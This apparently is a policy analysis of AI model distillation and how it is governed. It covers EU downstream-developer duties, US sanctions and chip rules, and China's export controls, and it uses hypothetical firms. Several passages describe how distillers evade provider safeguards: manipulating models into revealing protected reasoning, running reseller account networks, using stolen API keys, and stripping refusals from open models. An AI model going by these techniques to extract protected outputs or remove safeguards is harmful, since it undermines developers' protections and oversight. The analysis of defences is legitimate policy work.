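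A president who imposes a restriction without a new law faces another obstacle. The statute behind many such restrictions, including the one on Kaspersky, doesn't let the president ban imports of "informational materials". Federal judges blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok, in 2020, partly for this reason. No court seems to have decided whether model weights are informational materials, or whether they are speech.

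Procurement bans are the safest measures legally, because a government has wide freedom to choose the software it uses. Measures that reach further beyond government would achieve more but are more open to legal challenge.

### European duties on developers who modify a model

The European Union requires documents from downstream developers rather than banning models. Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents, and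 protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also recognises that modifying a general-purpose model can produce a new one, but it doesn't say how much modification that takes. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung noted in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) that the EU's AI Office expected very few downstream developers to be covered. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the original training compute.

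Reaching the threshold takes a great deal of compute. Suppose Cedar fine-tunes Inkling, and each token takes about as much compute as it did in pretraining. Inkling was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, so Cedar would reach the threshold after about 15 trillion. The 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for its distilled models come to about 5.6 billion tokens if each has 7,000, so Cedar would have to run the whole set through Inkling more than 2,500 times.

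If Birch hasn't disclosed how much compute it used and Cedar can't find out or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of $10^{25}$ operations if Birch's model poses systemic risk, and a third of $10^{23}$ if it doesn't. For a model the size of Inkling, even the lower figure allows more than 130 billion tokens of fine-tuning.

A developer who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, including any new training data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the developer also takes on the heavier duties.

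Learning from a model's outputs doesn't count as modifying it. What matters is whose weights Cedar starts from:

| What Cedar does with Birch's model | What the EU rules compare Cedar's compute with |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes Birch's weights | A third of the compute used to train Birch's model |
| Fine-tunes a Qwen model on Birch's answers | A third of the compute used to train the Qwen model |
| Trains its own model from scratch, partly on Birch's answers | The guidelines' general threshold of $10^{23}$ operations |

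In the third case, Cedar is an ordinary provider if its model passes the threshold and can generate language, whether or not its training data included Birch's answers. Thinking Machines is in this position in Europe with Inkling. It is responsible for Inkling as its own model, not as a modified version of Kimi K2.5.

Distillation could still raise Cedar's compute total. The preamble to the Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's training compute, so if Cedar runs Birch's model to produce training data, that compute should count too. It is less clear how to count ready-made data that Cedar downloads.

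### Should downstream developers have duties of their own?

Williams and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, set out the case for and against regulating downstream developers directly. Their main argument in favour is that downstream developers can easily undo the effects of rules for the original developer. If a law makes Birch train its model to refuse requests about chemical weapons, and Cedar removes the refusals, the regulator needs some power over Cedar. Direct rules would also help well-meaning developers know what to check, and regulators could use even a simple register to see who is modifying what.

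Small changes can also add a lot of capability. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and colleagues of techniques for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. This is a serious problem for the EU's threshold, because a modification that uses 1% of the original compute is more than thirty times too small to reach it, yet could make the model considerably more dangerous.

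The arguments against are mostly practical:

- There are thousands of downstream developers, including students, hospitals and multinational companies, and few regulators.
- Compliance costs weigh most on small companies, which might leave the market or ignore the rules.
- A developer may not know enough about the original model to tell whether fine-tuning has weakened its safeguards.
- A low threshold covers too many harmless projects, and a high one misses dangerous ones.

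Williams and colleagues also found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model had caused harm. In 2026, however, Casper and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that people misuse modified models, but the worst offenders are already breaking criminal law and are unlikely to register with an AI regulator.

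The alternative is to put the duties on the original developer, who could vet customers, monitor their fine-tuning and revoke access if they break the rules. Williams and colleagues concede that many of these duties are impractical for open models. Birch can't revoke access to weights it has published, but before release it can test what its model does when someone strips out the refusals, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling.

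They recommend starting with voluntary guidance, adding duties for original developers, and regulating downstream developers only if modified models still cause enough harm. Even then, they suggest a narrow test:

1. Is the original model already regulated? If not, the downstream developer has no duties.
2. Did the developer knowingly alter the model's safeguards in a significant way? If so, the duties apply.
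3. If not, did the developer have other reasons to think the change could create unacceptable risk? Signs might include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in ability on high-risk tasks, or heavy use of compute.

A developer who meets the test would have to register and show either that the modification doesn't raise risk to an unacceptable level or that new safeguards deal with the risk. Cedar would have these duties if it removed the refusals from Birch's model to sell an "uncensored" version, but not if it fine-tuned the model to draft contracts. The test is better targeted than a compute threshold alone, because removing refusals takes very little compute.

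The test has a gap for distillation. Williams and colleagues define a downstream developer as someone who modifies another developer's model. If Cedar uses Birch's model only as a teacher, it hasn't altered any of Birch's safeguards, though its student may never have learned them. Cedar would then be an original developer, and if its model were too small for the rules on those, it would have no duties at all. A regulator could close the gap by looking at what the finished model can do, however Cedar made it. Tech Policy Press takes a similar approach, arguing that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

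Any of these duties would bind Cedar if it sells a product under its own name. They would be much harder to enforce against a developer who uploads an uncensored model under a pseudonym. A regulator could ask the hosting platform to remove the model and identify the uploader, but the platform may not know who it was if the account used a throwaway email address and a VPN.

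## What can a government do about a foreign intermediary?

So many people download Birch's weights that rules for them are hard to enforce. Acting against Birch might work better because it is a single company. But the companies that US agencies accuse of distillation are in China. Suppose that Alder and Cedar are American and Birch is a Chinese company that rents some of its computing power in Malaysia.

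| Act | Where it happens | Rules that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Birch queries Alder's model | Birch's staff are in China, its resellers may be elsewhere, and Alder's servers are in the United States | US contract, trade-secret and computer-crime law, if a court can make Birch pay |
| Birch trains its own model | On chips in China and in Malaysia | US export controls on the chips |
| Birch publishes the weights | China | Chinese export controls |
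| A platform hosts the weights | Wherever the platform is | The law of that country |
| Cedar downloads the weights | The United States | US rules on users, and sanctions if Washington imposes them on Birch |

The US government can't order Birch to stop publishing. It can only withhold things Birch wants from Americans, such as chips, payments and access to models.

### The memorandum and the bill

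On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum to federal agencies on what it calls adversarial distillation. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), whose author had earlier argued for sanctions, lists the memorandum's commitments. Agencies will tell AI companies what they know about distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices. These steps help Alder protect its API. The only commitment that concerns Birch is a promise to "explore a range of measures" against foreign actors, which carries no penalty.

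The memorandum names no companies (Defense One, 2026). The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the US think tank IAPS, welcomed the memorandum but called for specific penalties and a policy that links distillation to access to advanced chips.

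Congress was working on penalties at the same time. According to The Next Web, members introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. Under the committee's version:

1. The executive branch would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies had extracted abilities from US models, and who had supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
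2. It would publish a list of the attackers, report to Congress and update its findings every year for three years.
3. Officials from several departments would vote on whether to add each company, along with certain majority-owned affiliates, to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist.
4. The president could also freeze the company's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it, but would not have to.

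The bill doesn't seem to have become law by early December. Its two penalties add little, because the president and the Commerce Department can already impose them. The published findings would add more, because the government would have to assess how much distillation contributes to each company's models, which Just Security concedes the public record does not show.

Publishing an official finding against Birch could also affect Cedar, because it would give Cedar much clearer notice than a newspaper report or an accusation from Alder. In a trade-secret case, Alder could cite the finding to argue that Cedar should have known where the model came from, although Alder would still have to prove that there was a secret.

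Just Security argues that the president's discretion over sanctions is useful because a threat that the president can withdraw gives Chinese companies a reason to change their behaviour, but that is true only if the companies believe the threat.

### Bessent's threat and Beijing's answer

The most explicit threat came in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese developers that had built their models on theft, and claimed that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Two days later he wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property.

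A planted watermark would be strong evidence that a model had trained on the output of American models, but it wouldn't show how the developer got that output. Bessent may have meant something looser, such as a model calling itself Claude, and no test results seem to be public.

Also in July, US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

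Both governments therefore accept in principle that theft is wrong, but they disagree about whether distillation is theft. Alder's weak legal position helps Beijing, because Chinese regulators have little reason to treat distillation as theft if US courts have not decided that distilling a closed model breaks trade-secret law. Beijing also has its own interest in distillation. A policy package that eight Chinese agencies published in January encourages it for industry, though the package doesn't tell companies to distill American models. Some Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, so a clear answer from Beijing might change what they do.

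Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the fraud but not distillation itself. He argues that every major developer distills and that a ban would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. Using false accounts and evading access controls are easier to define than distillation, and also harder to justify. He expects enforcement to slow Chinese progress but not stop it, because Chinese companies do serious research of their own.

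### Listings up to December 2026

By early December 2026 the US government had apparently not sanctioned any company, or put one on the Entity List, for distillation. An interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the list in 2025, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the administration was holding off to avoid friction with Beijing. The reports describe the companies as national security risks and don't mention distillation as the reason for listing them.

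On 23 November the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, one of the companies accused of distillation. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* that the department cited a risk that Apex and six other companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but gave no details of any violation by Apex. Alibaba denies that Apex ever diverted chips.

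Z.AI is a better guide to what a listing can do, because the Commerce Department listed the company in January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, saying it had helped China's military modernisation. Since then Z.AI has published open-weight models, including GLM 5.2, that Americans can download. The US agencies also accuse it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released after the listing. If the accusation is true, the listing didn't stop Z.AI from querying American models, publishing the results or finding users.

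### What the Entity List does to a downloader

The list restricts what people may send to a listed company. Anyone sending it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, which the Commerce Department usually refuses. When Cedar downloads Birch's weights, the file comes from the listed company, so the listing does not forbid the download.

Cedar could need a licence if it sent something back, such as unpublished technical data that would help Birch improve its model. A listing might not even stop Alder from selling answers to Birch, because BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing over a network is not in itself an export.

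A listing would hurt Birch mainly by limiting its access to chips, and Birch now has more access to lose. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers applications case by case if the seller meets certain conditions. A listing could take away Birch's chance to buy these chips.

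Cedar might notice the effects indirectly. Just Security expects that American cloud companies, API resellers and model-sharing platforms with commercial ties to a listed developer would have to screen their dealings with it. Some might drop the developer's models to avoid the screening, although they could lawfully keep hosting them.

### Sanctions and free files

Sanctions would create more problems for Cedar. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can freeze a foreign company's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal in any property in which it has an interest. If Birch were sanctioned, Cedar could not pay it for API access, technical support or a commercial licence. Treasury can fine a company that breaks sanctions by mistake, so Cedar couldn't rely on ignorance as it could in a trade-secret case.

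It is less clear whether Cedar could still download or use free weights. The same act contains the exemption for "informational materials" that helped to defeat the first TikTok ban. It protects information in any format, whether or not the exchange is commercial. In several sanctions programmes, Treasury limits the exemption to works that already exist, which excludes works made to order. If weights count as informational materials, the exemption would probably cover a finished file on a public website but not a version that Birch fine-tuned specially for Cedar. Weights might not count, though, because people use them as a working part of a product, much as they use ordinary software.

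Cedar could also argue that its copy is not Birch's property. The nearest precedent concerns Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, but told Americans that they could still copy its open-source code, post it online and teach it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Treasury could not sanction the service's permanent programs, because nobody could own or control them. Treasury lifted the sanctions the following year.

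Birch can't change or switch off Cedar's copy either. But unlike those programs, the weights have an identifiable publisher and come with a licence, and Treasury's definition of property includes copyrights and contracts. If Birch owns a copyright in the weights, it arguably has an interest in every copy. Moonshot's licence might strengthen the connection, since it requires very large commercial products to display the Kimi name.

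Treasury could settle the question by issuing a general licence, which permits a class of dealings. Just Security recommends such licences, along with time for companies to wind down their dealings, because sanctions would raise hard questions for American firms that have built products on Chinese open weights. Without a general licence, a cautious company might well drop Birch's model even if it had a good argument for keeping it.

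### The rule on rented chips

The strictest US measure in force deals with a gap in the controls on chips and does not mention distillation. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best processors could rent them in Malaysia and send its training data there.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap, effective three days later. Anyone who exports advanced chips or transfers them abroad now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to give companies based in China, or in other countries under US arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP). The rule regulates the hardware, so the government did not have to reclassify computing over a network as an export.

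A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the threshold comes to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989\times16}\approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

TechCrunch's figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips is consistent with this, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats that figure.

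To see what 758 chips can do, assume that they run at 40% of their peak speed, or about $3\times10^{17}$ operations per second in total. The same rule of thumb that put Inkling's pretraining at $1.1\times10^{25}$ operations then gives:

| Job, for a model like Inkling | Operations | Time on 758 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 45 trillion tokens | $1.1\times10^{25}$ | About 14 months |
| One pass over 800,000 samples of a teacher's answers, at 7,000 tokens each | $1.4\times10^{21}$ | About 77 minutes |

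These figures are rough, and chips can work faster with 8-bit numbers, but the two jobs differ by a factor of about 8,000. Below the threshold, Birch can fine-tune on as many of Alder's answers as it can collect, but it can't easily build a large new model to fine-tune. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because the model has to write millions of answers of its own.

The rule has several provisions against evasion:

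- Data centres count as one if they are networked to share work and copy data as a single system.
- According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence is also necessary if someone else uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted company. Birch can't avoid the rule by hiring a Singaporean firm to train the model.
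- If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of the forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever the customer, unless the recipient is a US-based company that meets reporting requirements.

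The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says in its summary that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips.

*BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad, notes that the text doesn't settle whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all restricted customers together. Suppose five Chinese companies each rent 200 H100s from the same data centre. Each has about 3.2 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they have 15.8 million.

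Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more computing power than the threshold must have a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue, and AnJie Broad stresses that an application is not enough. Under guidance from 1 December, the Commerce Department will consider requests case by case, according to *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Morrison Foerster calls the department's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable. It suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on the method of adding up computing power across linked data centres.

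### GLM-5.5 and the next Kimi

Reports of delays at Chinese companies appeared within days. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, the roughly 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, and thought the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing power.

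The rule had been in force only a week, so it probably had little to do with the missed November date. The account of the safeguards matters more for the dispute over how much Chinese models depend on distillation. If Z.AI had to delay a flagship because it could no longer collect American models' answers, it relied on those answers more than Chinese officials admit. But that explanation comes from one anonymous source, who called it a partial cause, and models of this size often run late for ordinary technical reasons. The forecast for Moonshot assumes a complete loss of access, while the rule allows licences and does not cover smaller amounts of computing.

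Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, told VOA that blocking distillation would take effect sooner than limiting computing power, because distillation feeds the post-training that companies do between flagship models, while limits on computing power would have a major impact on pretraining. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, which came out on 23 November, reuses an older 750-billion-parameter model. According to the company, changes to the design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is true, a company that can't pretrain a larger model can still improve the one it has.

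The effect will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on Chinese chips. He expects it to be clear in 2027 whether those systems can sustain long training runs. If they can, withholding American technology will give Washington less leverage.

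### China's own export controls

Beijing has more power over Birch than Washington does. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce published Announcement 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports, prohibiting the export of 14 and requiring a licence for the other 26. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the additions include solar cells and gene therapies, but most concern AI, including chip design, AI agents, training data and cyber capabilities.

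The draft would require a licence to export a frontier model's weights, along with private material such as its source code, architecture design and training methods. A model is covered if it meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least $10^{26}$ operations to train it. No released Chinese model was thought to have crossed this line by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
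- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. ChinaTalk counts four such Chinese models, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the global top ten in a mainstream evaluation. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or even how often people use the model.

The ranking condition could apply to many models, because the draft does not specify whose rankings count. It could also cover a fairly weak but very popular model.

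The ministry invited comments for a month, so the final version may differ, but an interim rule took effect at once. Until the new catalogue comes into force, Chinese exporters must register any export of the 40 technologies in advance. This applies when a company assigns a technology to a foreign owner, licenses it abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk connects the provision on foreign control to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed.

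ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to decide what to license. Unlike a licence, registration doesn't require the ministry's approval, but it gives officials advance notice of a release.

### Is publishing weights an export?

The draft doesn't give a clear answer. The MIT licence grants rights to anyone who obtains a copy, so a company that publishes weights under it has arguably licensed them abroad. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

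China's regulations on technology trade define an export as a transfer abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation. A free download has no buyer or partner, so it may fall outside that definition. The ministry also said in published answers to questions that the controls don't cover technology already made public through open weights or academic papers.

The exclusion for public technology protects Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July, but not Moonshot's next model, which is private until release. If releasing a model counts as exporting it, Moonshot would need a licence before publishing. If it doesn't, a developer could avoid the licence by publishing the model instead of selling it to one foreign customer, which would make the control on weights nearly pointless. Beijing is therefore more likely to treat at least some releases as exports.

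| | US AI Diffusion Rule | China's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | $10^{26}$ | $10^{26}$ |
| Conditions based on size or ranking | None | 2 trillion parameters, or a top-ten ranking |
| Weights that are already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Publishing new weights | No licence needed | Unclear |
| Status | Never enforced, repealed in November 2026 | Draft, with registration already in force |

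GLM-5.5, with 3 trillion parameters, would be over the size limit. Z.AI may therefore face American export controls on the chips and Chinese export controls on the finished model. ChinaTalk points out that the exclusion for public technology gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

### If Beijing ended the supply

A Chinese licensing system could stop Chinese companies from releasing new weights, which no US measure can do. Moonshot and Alibaba have offices, staff and owners in China, so they can't publish against the government's wishes for long.

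Beijing has reasons not to go that far. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese developers trust, worldwide users and brand recognition. American companies that build on Qwen or Kimi also have a reason to lobby against US restrictions. But Beijing has recently used the catalogue as leverage, mostly for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, which other countries depend on China to supply. They may now depend on its open models too. Selective licences and delays for the largest models seem more likely than a complete stop.

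A ban on new releases would hurt Cedar more slowly than a ban on magnets would hurt a factory. A factory uses up its magnets and needs new ones within weeks, but Cedar can run the same weights for years. The harm would grow only as other models improved and Birch's did not. Cedar could also switch to American open-weight models such as Inkling, which has already acquired some of Kimi K2.5's capabilities.

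If Birch kept its next model private and sold access through an API, it would be a closed developer like Alder. Cedar would have to collect answers through an account, without seeing the full probabilities, and Birch could forbid Cedar to train a competing model on the answers. China could then complain about customers distilling its models, as Washington now complains about Chinese customers.

### Copies and hosts elsewhere

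Every one of these measures acts on future conduct, and the published files are already in many countries.

| Measure | What copies and hosts in third countries leave of it |
|---|---|
| Entity List | No effect on the files, which anyone may go on downloading, even from Birch |
| US sanctions | American platforms might remove Birch's page, but a host in France or China could keep its own |
| Rule on rented chips | Fewer new models, while existing ones remain available to fine-tune |
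| China's licences | No effect on public weights, and no control over foreigners who build on them |

Suppose Birch publishes a model in March and the United States sanctions Birch in June. In July Dogwood, now a Brazilian company, downloads the model from a French site, fine-tunes it and publishes the result under a new name. In August Cedar downloads Dogwood's version. Cedar has paid Birch nothing and may never have heard of it. Treasury could argue that Birch still has an interest in the weights, but Cedar would have to trace the model's ancestry to learn that the sanctions might apply. If Dogwood had used Birch's model only as a teacher, Treasury's argument would be much weaker, because Dogwood's model would contain none of Birch's parameters.

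A research institute's analysis, cited by Just Security, argues that a few Chinese companies extract abilities from American models and that other Chinese companies then pick them up from open-weight releases and published techniques. Controls on named companies can't easily stop this. The House bill would cover certain affiliates of a listed company, but not an unrelated competitor that downloads its model.

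Data centres that evade the chip rule are easy to notice because they import hardware, use a lot of electricity and rent buildings, so Washington can threaten countries that allow the evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Governments have no comparable way to count copies of a model. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on one portable drive.

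## What can control at the source still achieve?

Nobody can recall weights that Birch has already published, but Alder can try to keep its answers out of Birch's next model. Alder decides who gets an account, sees every request and chooses what its API returns. If Birch can't collect new answers from Alder, Cedar can't inherit new capability from Alder through Birch.

### Accounts and traffic

In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types distillers had exploited most often. Wildeford and Bearman want closed developers to verify the identity of API customers too, especially bulk buyers, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. Anthropic's identity checks cover consumers but, according to Techzine, not business or API customers, although Anthropic says distillers send much of their traffic through the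 API.

Identity checks wouldn't stop everyone. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), MiniMax set up a service that resells OpenAI's models and Claude through a shell company with no visible link to MiniMax. Such a company can have genuine registration papers. Resellers also use API keys stolen from legitimate businesses, and those businesses would already have passed any check.

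Providers can seldom identify a distiller from a single request, because the methods that the Frontier Model Forum lists, such as having a model grade answers or explain its reasoning, all have innocent uses. They therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of variations on one prompt from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Banning those accounts one by one achieves little because the reseller opens new ones, so Anthropic tries to connect a whole network to one organisation and act against all of it. Even that may not be enough, since the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 that it attributed to Alibaba.

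The pattern disappears when the requests come from real people. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese developer, trained on conversations with Claude that it had bought from data vendors. The vendors got them from apps and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) treats such purchases as harder to stop than direct querying. Alder sees only an ordinary customer's question, and the conversation is sold later, elsewhere.

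### Warnings between providers

Strong safeguards at one company can push distillers towards another. According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable 5 but gave up because the model's safeguards spoiled the results. Z.AI's staff then switched to another American developer's best model, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers. Anthropic says they chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

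If providers warned each other, distillers would have fewer companies to turn to. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum is an obvious channel for this, but its February brief describes methods of distillation and doesn't mention a system for exchanging warnings about particular accounts.

Antitrust law may discourage closer cooperation, since an agreement between competitors on which customers to refuse can look like a boycott. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill that would protect legitimate cooperation on AI security. Sharing a list of stolen credit cards should be easy to defend, but an agreement not to sell to a start-up because it might become a competitor would be harder.

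### Protecting the reasoning

Closed developers guard their models' reasoning traces most closely, but hiding them has proved difficult. Claude's API returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue reasoning from it. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these blocks, placed them in new conversations and got Claude to write out their contents.

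OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation active since at least the first week of July. Its operators manipulated the model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption.

Anthropic's main answer, introduced in autumn 2026, is a check described in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*:

1. Claude answers a message and returns its reasoning as an encrypted block.
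2. The customer sends the block back with the next message.
3. The API checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the block.
4. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the block removed instead, and Claude then answers without it.

On some models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. Distillers therefore can't move their collected blocks to new accounts after a ban.

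The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, so someone using a key stolen from an older account would not face it.

### How well do the defences work?

All the evidence comes from the providers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) gives early evidence that the company's new methods cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic measured this as a fall in reasoning tokens extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

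OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning from an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

These are large improvements, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its count would also fall if distillers found new ways around the defences. OpenAI's figure is an average over many attempts, while a distiller needs only one method that keeps working. Anthropic describes a developer that sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that succeeded. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked, the developer would have 24 to choose from. This is only an illustration, because the two companies measured different things.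 A provider can also block each technique once it notices it.

The remaining data could also be enough to matter. The table applies Anthropic's percentages to the campaigns it reported in September, with the simplifying assumption that a cut in reasoning tokens reduces exchanges by the same percentage.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
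|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 15.1 million | 1.5 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 2.3 million | 230,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 1.2 million | 121,000 |
| Z.AI | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 340,000 | 34,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 40,000 | 4,000 |

DeepSeek's distilled models learned from 800,000 samples, and a thousand were enough to noticeably improve a small student model. Even if its exchanges had been cut by 99%, Alibaba would have had nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used samples. But exchanges and samples aren't equivalent, because one long coding session can take hundreds of exchanges, and Z.AI used most of its exchanges to clean data it already had. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from distillation with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

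A distiller can also compensate for a lower rate by collecting for longer. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, so it could have collected 800,000 exchanges in under seven hours. At 1% of that rate, it would have needed about 27 days. Slower collection alone would delay a model by weeks, unless the distiller wanted far more data.

Another defence leaves the reasoning visible but alters it so that it makes poor training data. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) tested an early method of this kind, antidistillation sampling. It needed extra computation and sometimes garbled the reasoning even when the final answer was correct, for example by switching to another language in response to an English question. The paper proposes a method that keeps the text fluent. The protection may not last, though. *Distillation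 Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* reports that such defences fail easily once the student model is trained with reinforcement learning. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the student can unlearn bad habits it picked up from the altered reasoning.

### What would a delay cost downstream developers?

If the defences delay Birch's next model, a simple calculation can show what Cedar would lose. It uses two estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The best closed models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

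Let $g$ be the yearly gain and $d$ the number of months that blocking adds. If open-weight models otherwise keep pace, their users lose

$$\Delta = \frac{g\,d}{12}$$

index points. The results below are arithmetic on these assumptions, not a forecast. Delays of three and six months are roughly the size of those reported or forecast for Z.AI and Moonshot, although the rule on rented chips may account for part of those.

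| Delay added by blocking | Total lag behind closed models | Points behind closed models | Points lost through blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4.7 | 0 |
| 3 months | 7 months | 8.2 | 3.5 |
| 6 months | 10 months | 11.7 | 7.0 |

Cedar wouldn't lose 3.5 points overnight, because the models that Birch has already published stay available. Suppose Birch normally publishes a new model every January and July, each 7 points better than the last, and blocking pushes the July model back to October:

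- From January to July, Cedar loses nothing, since it would have used the January model anyway.
- From July to October, Cedar is still using the January model and is 7 points worse off than it would have been.
- From October, Cedar has the July model and has caught up.

If every later model is also three months late, Cedar is 7 points worse off for half of each year, or 3.5 points on average. If every model is six months late, Cedar is always one model behind. A company that uses Birch's model to sort invoices may not notice, because the January model can already do the job. A company waiting for a model that can do long programming tasks has to wait the full three or six months.

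The model leaves out several things, and most of them would make the loss smaller:

- **Answers that are already public.** Birch can still train on published datasets, on conversations that users have shared and on logs it buys from resellers.
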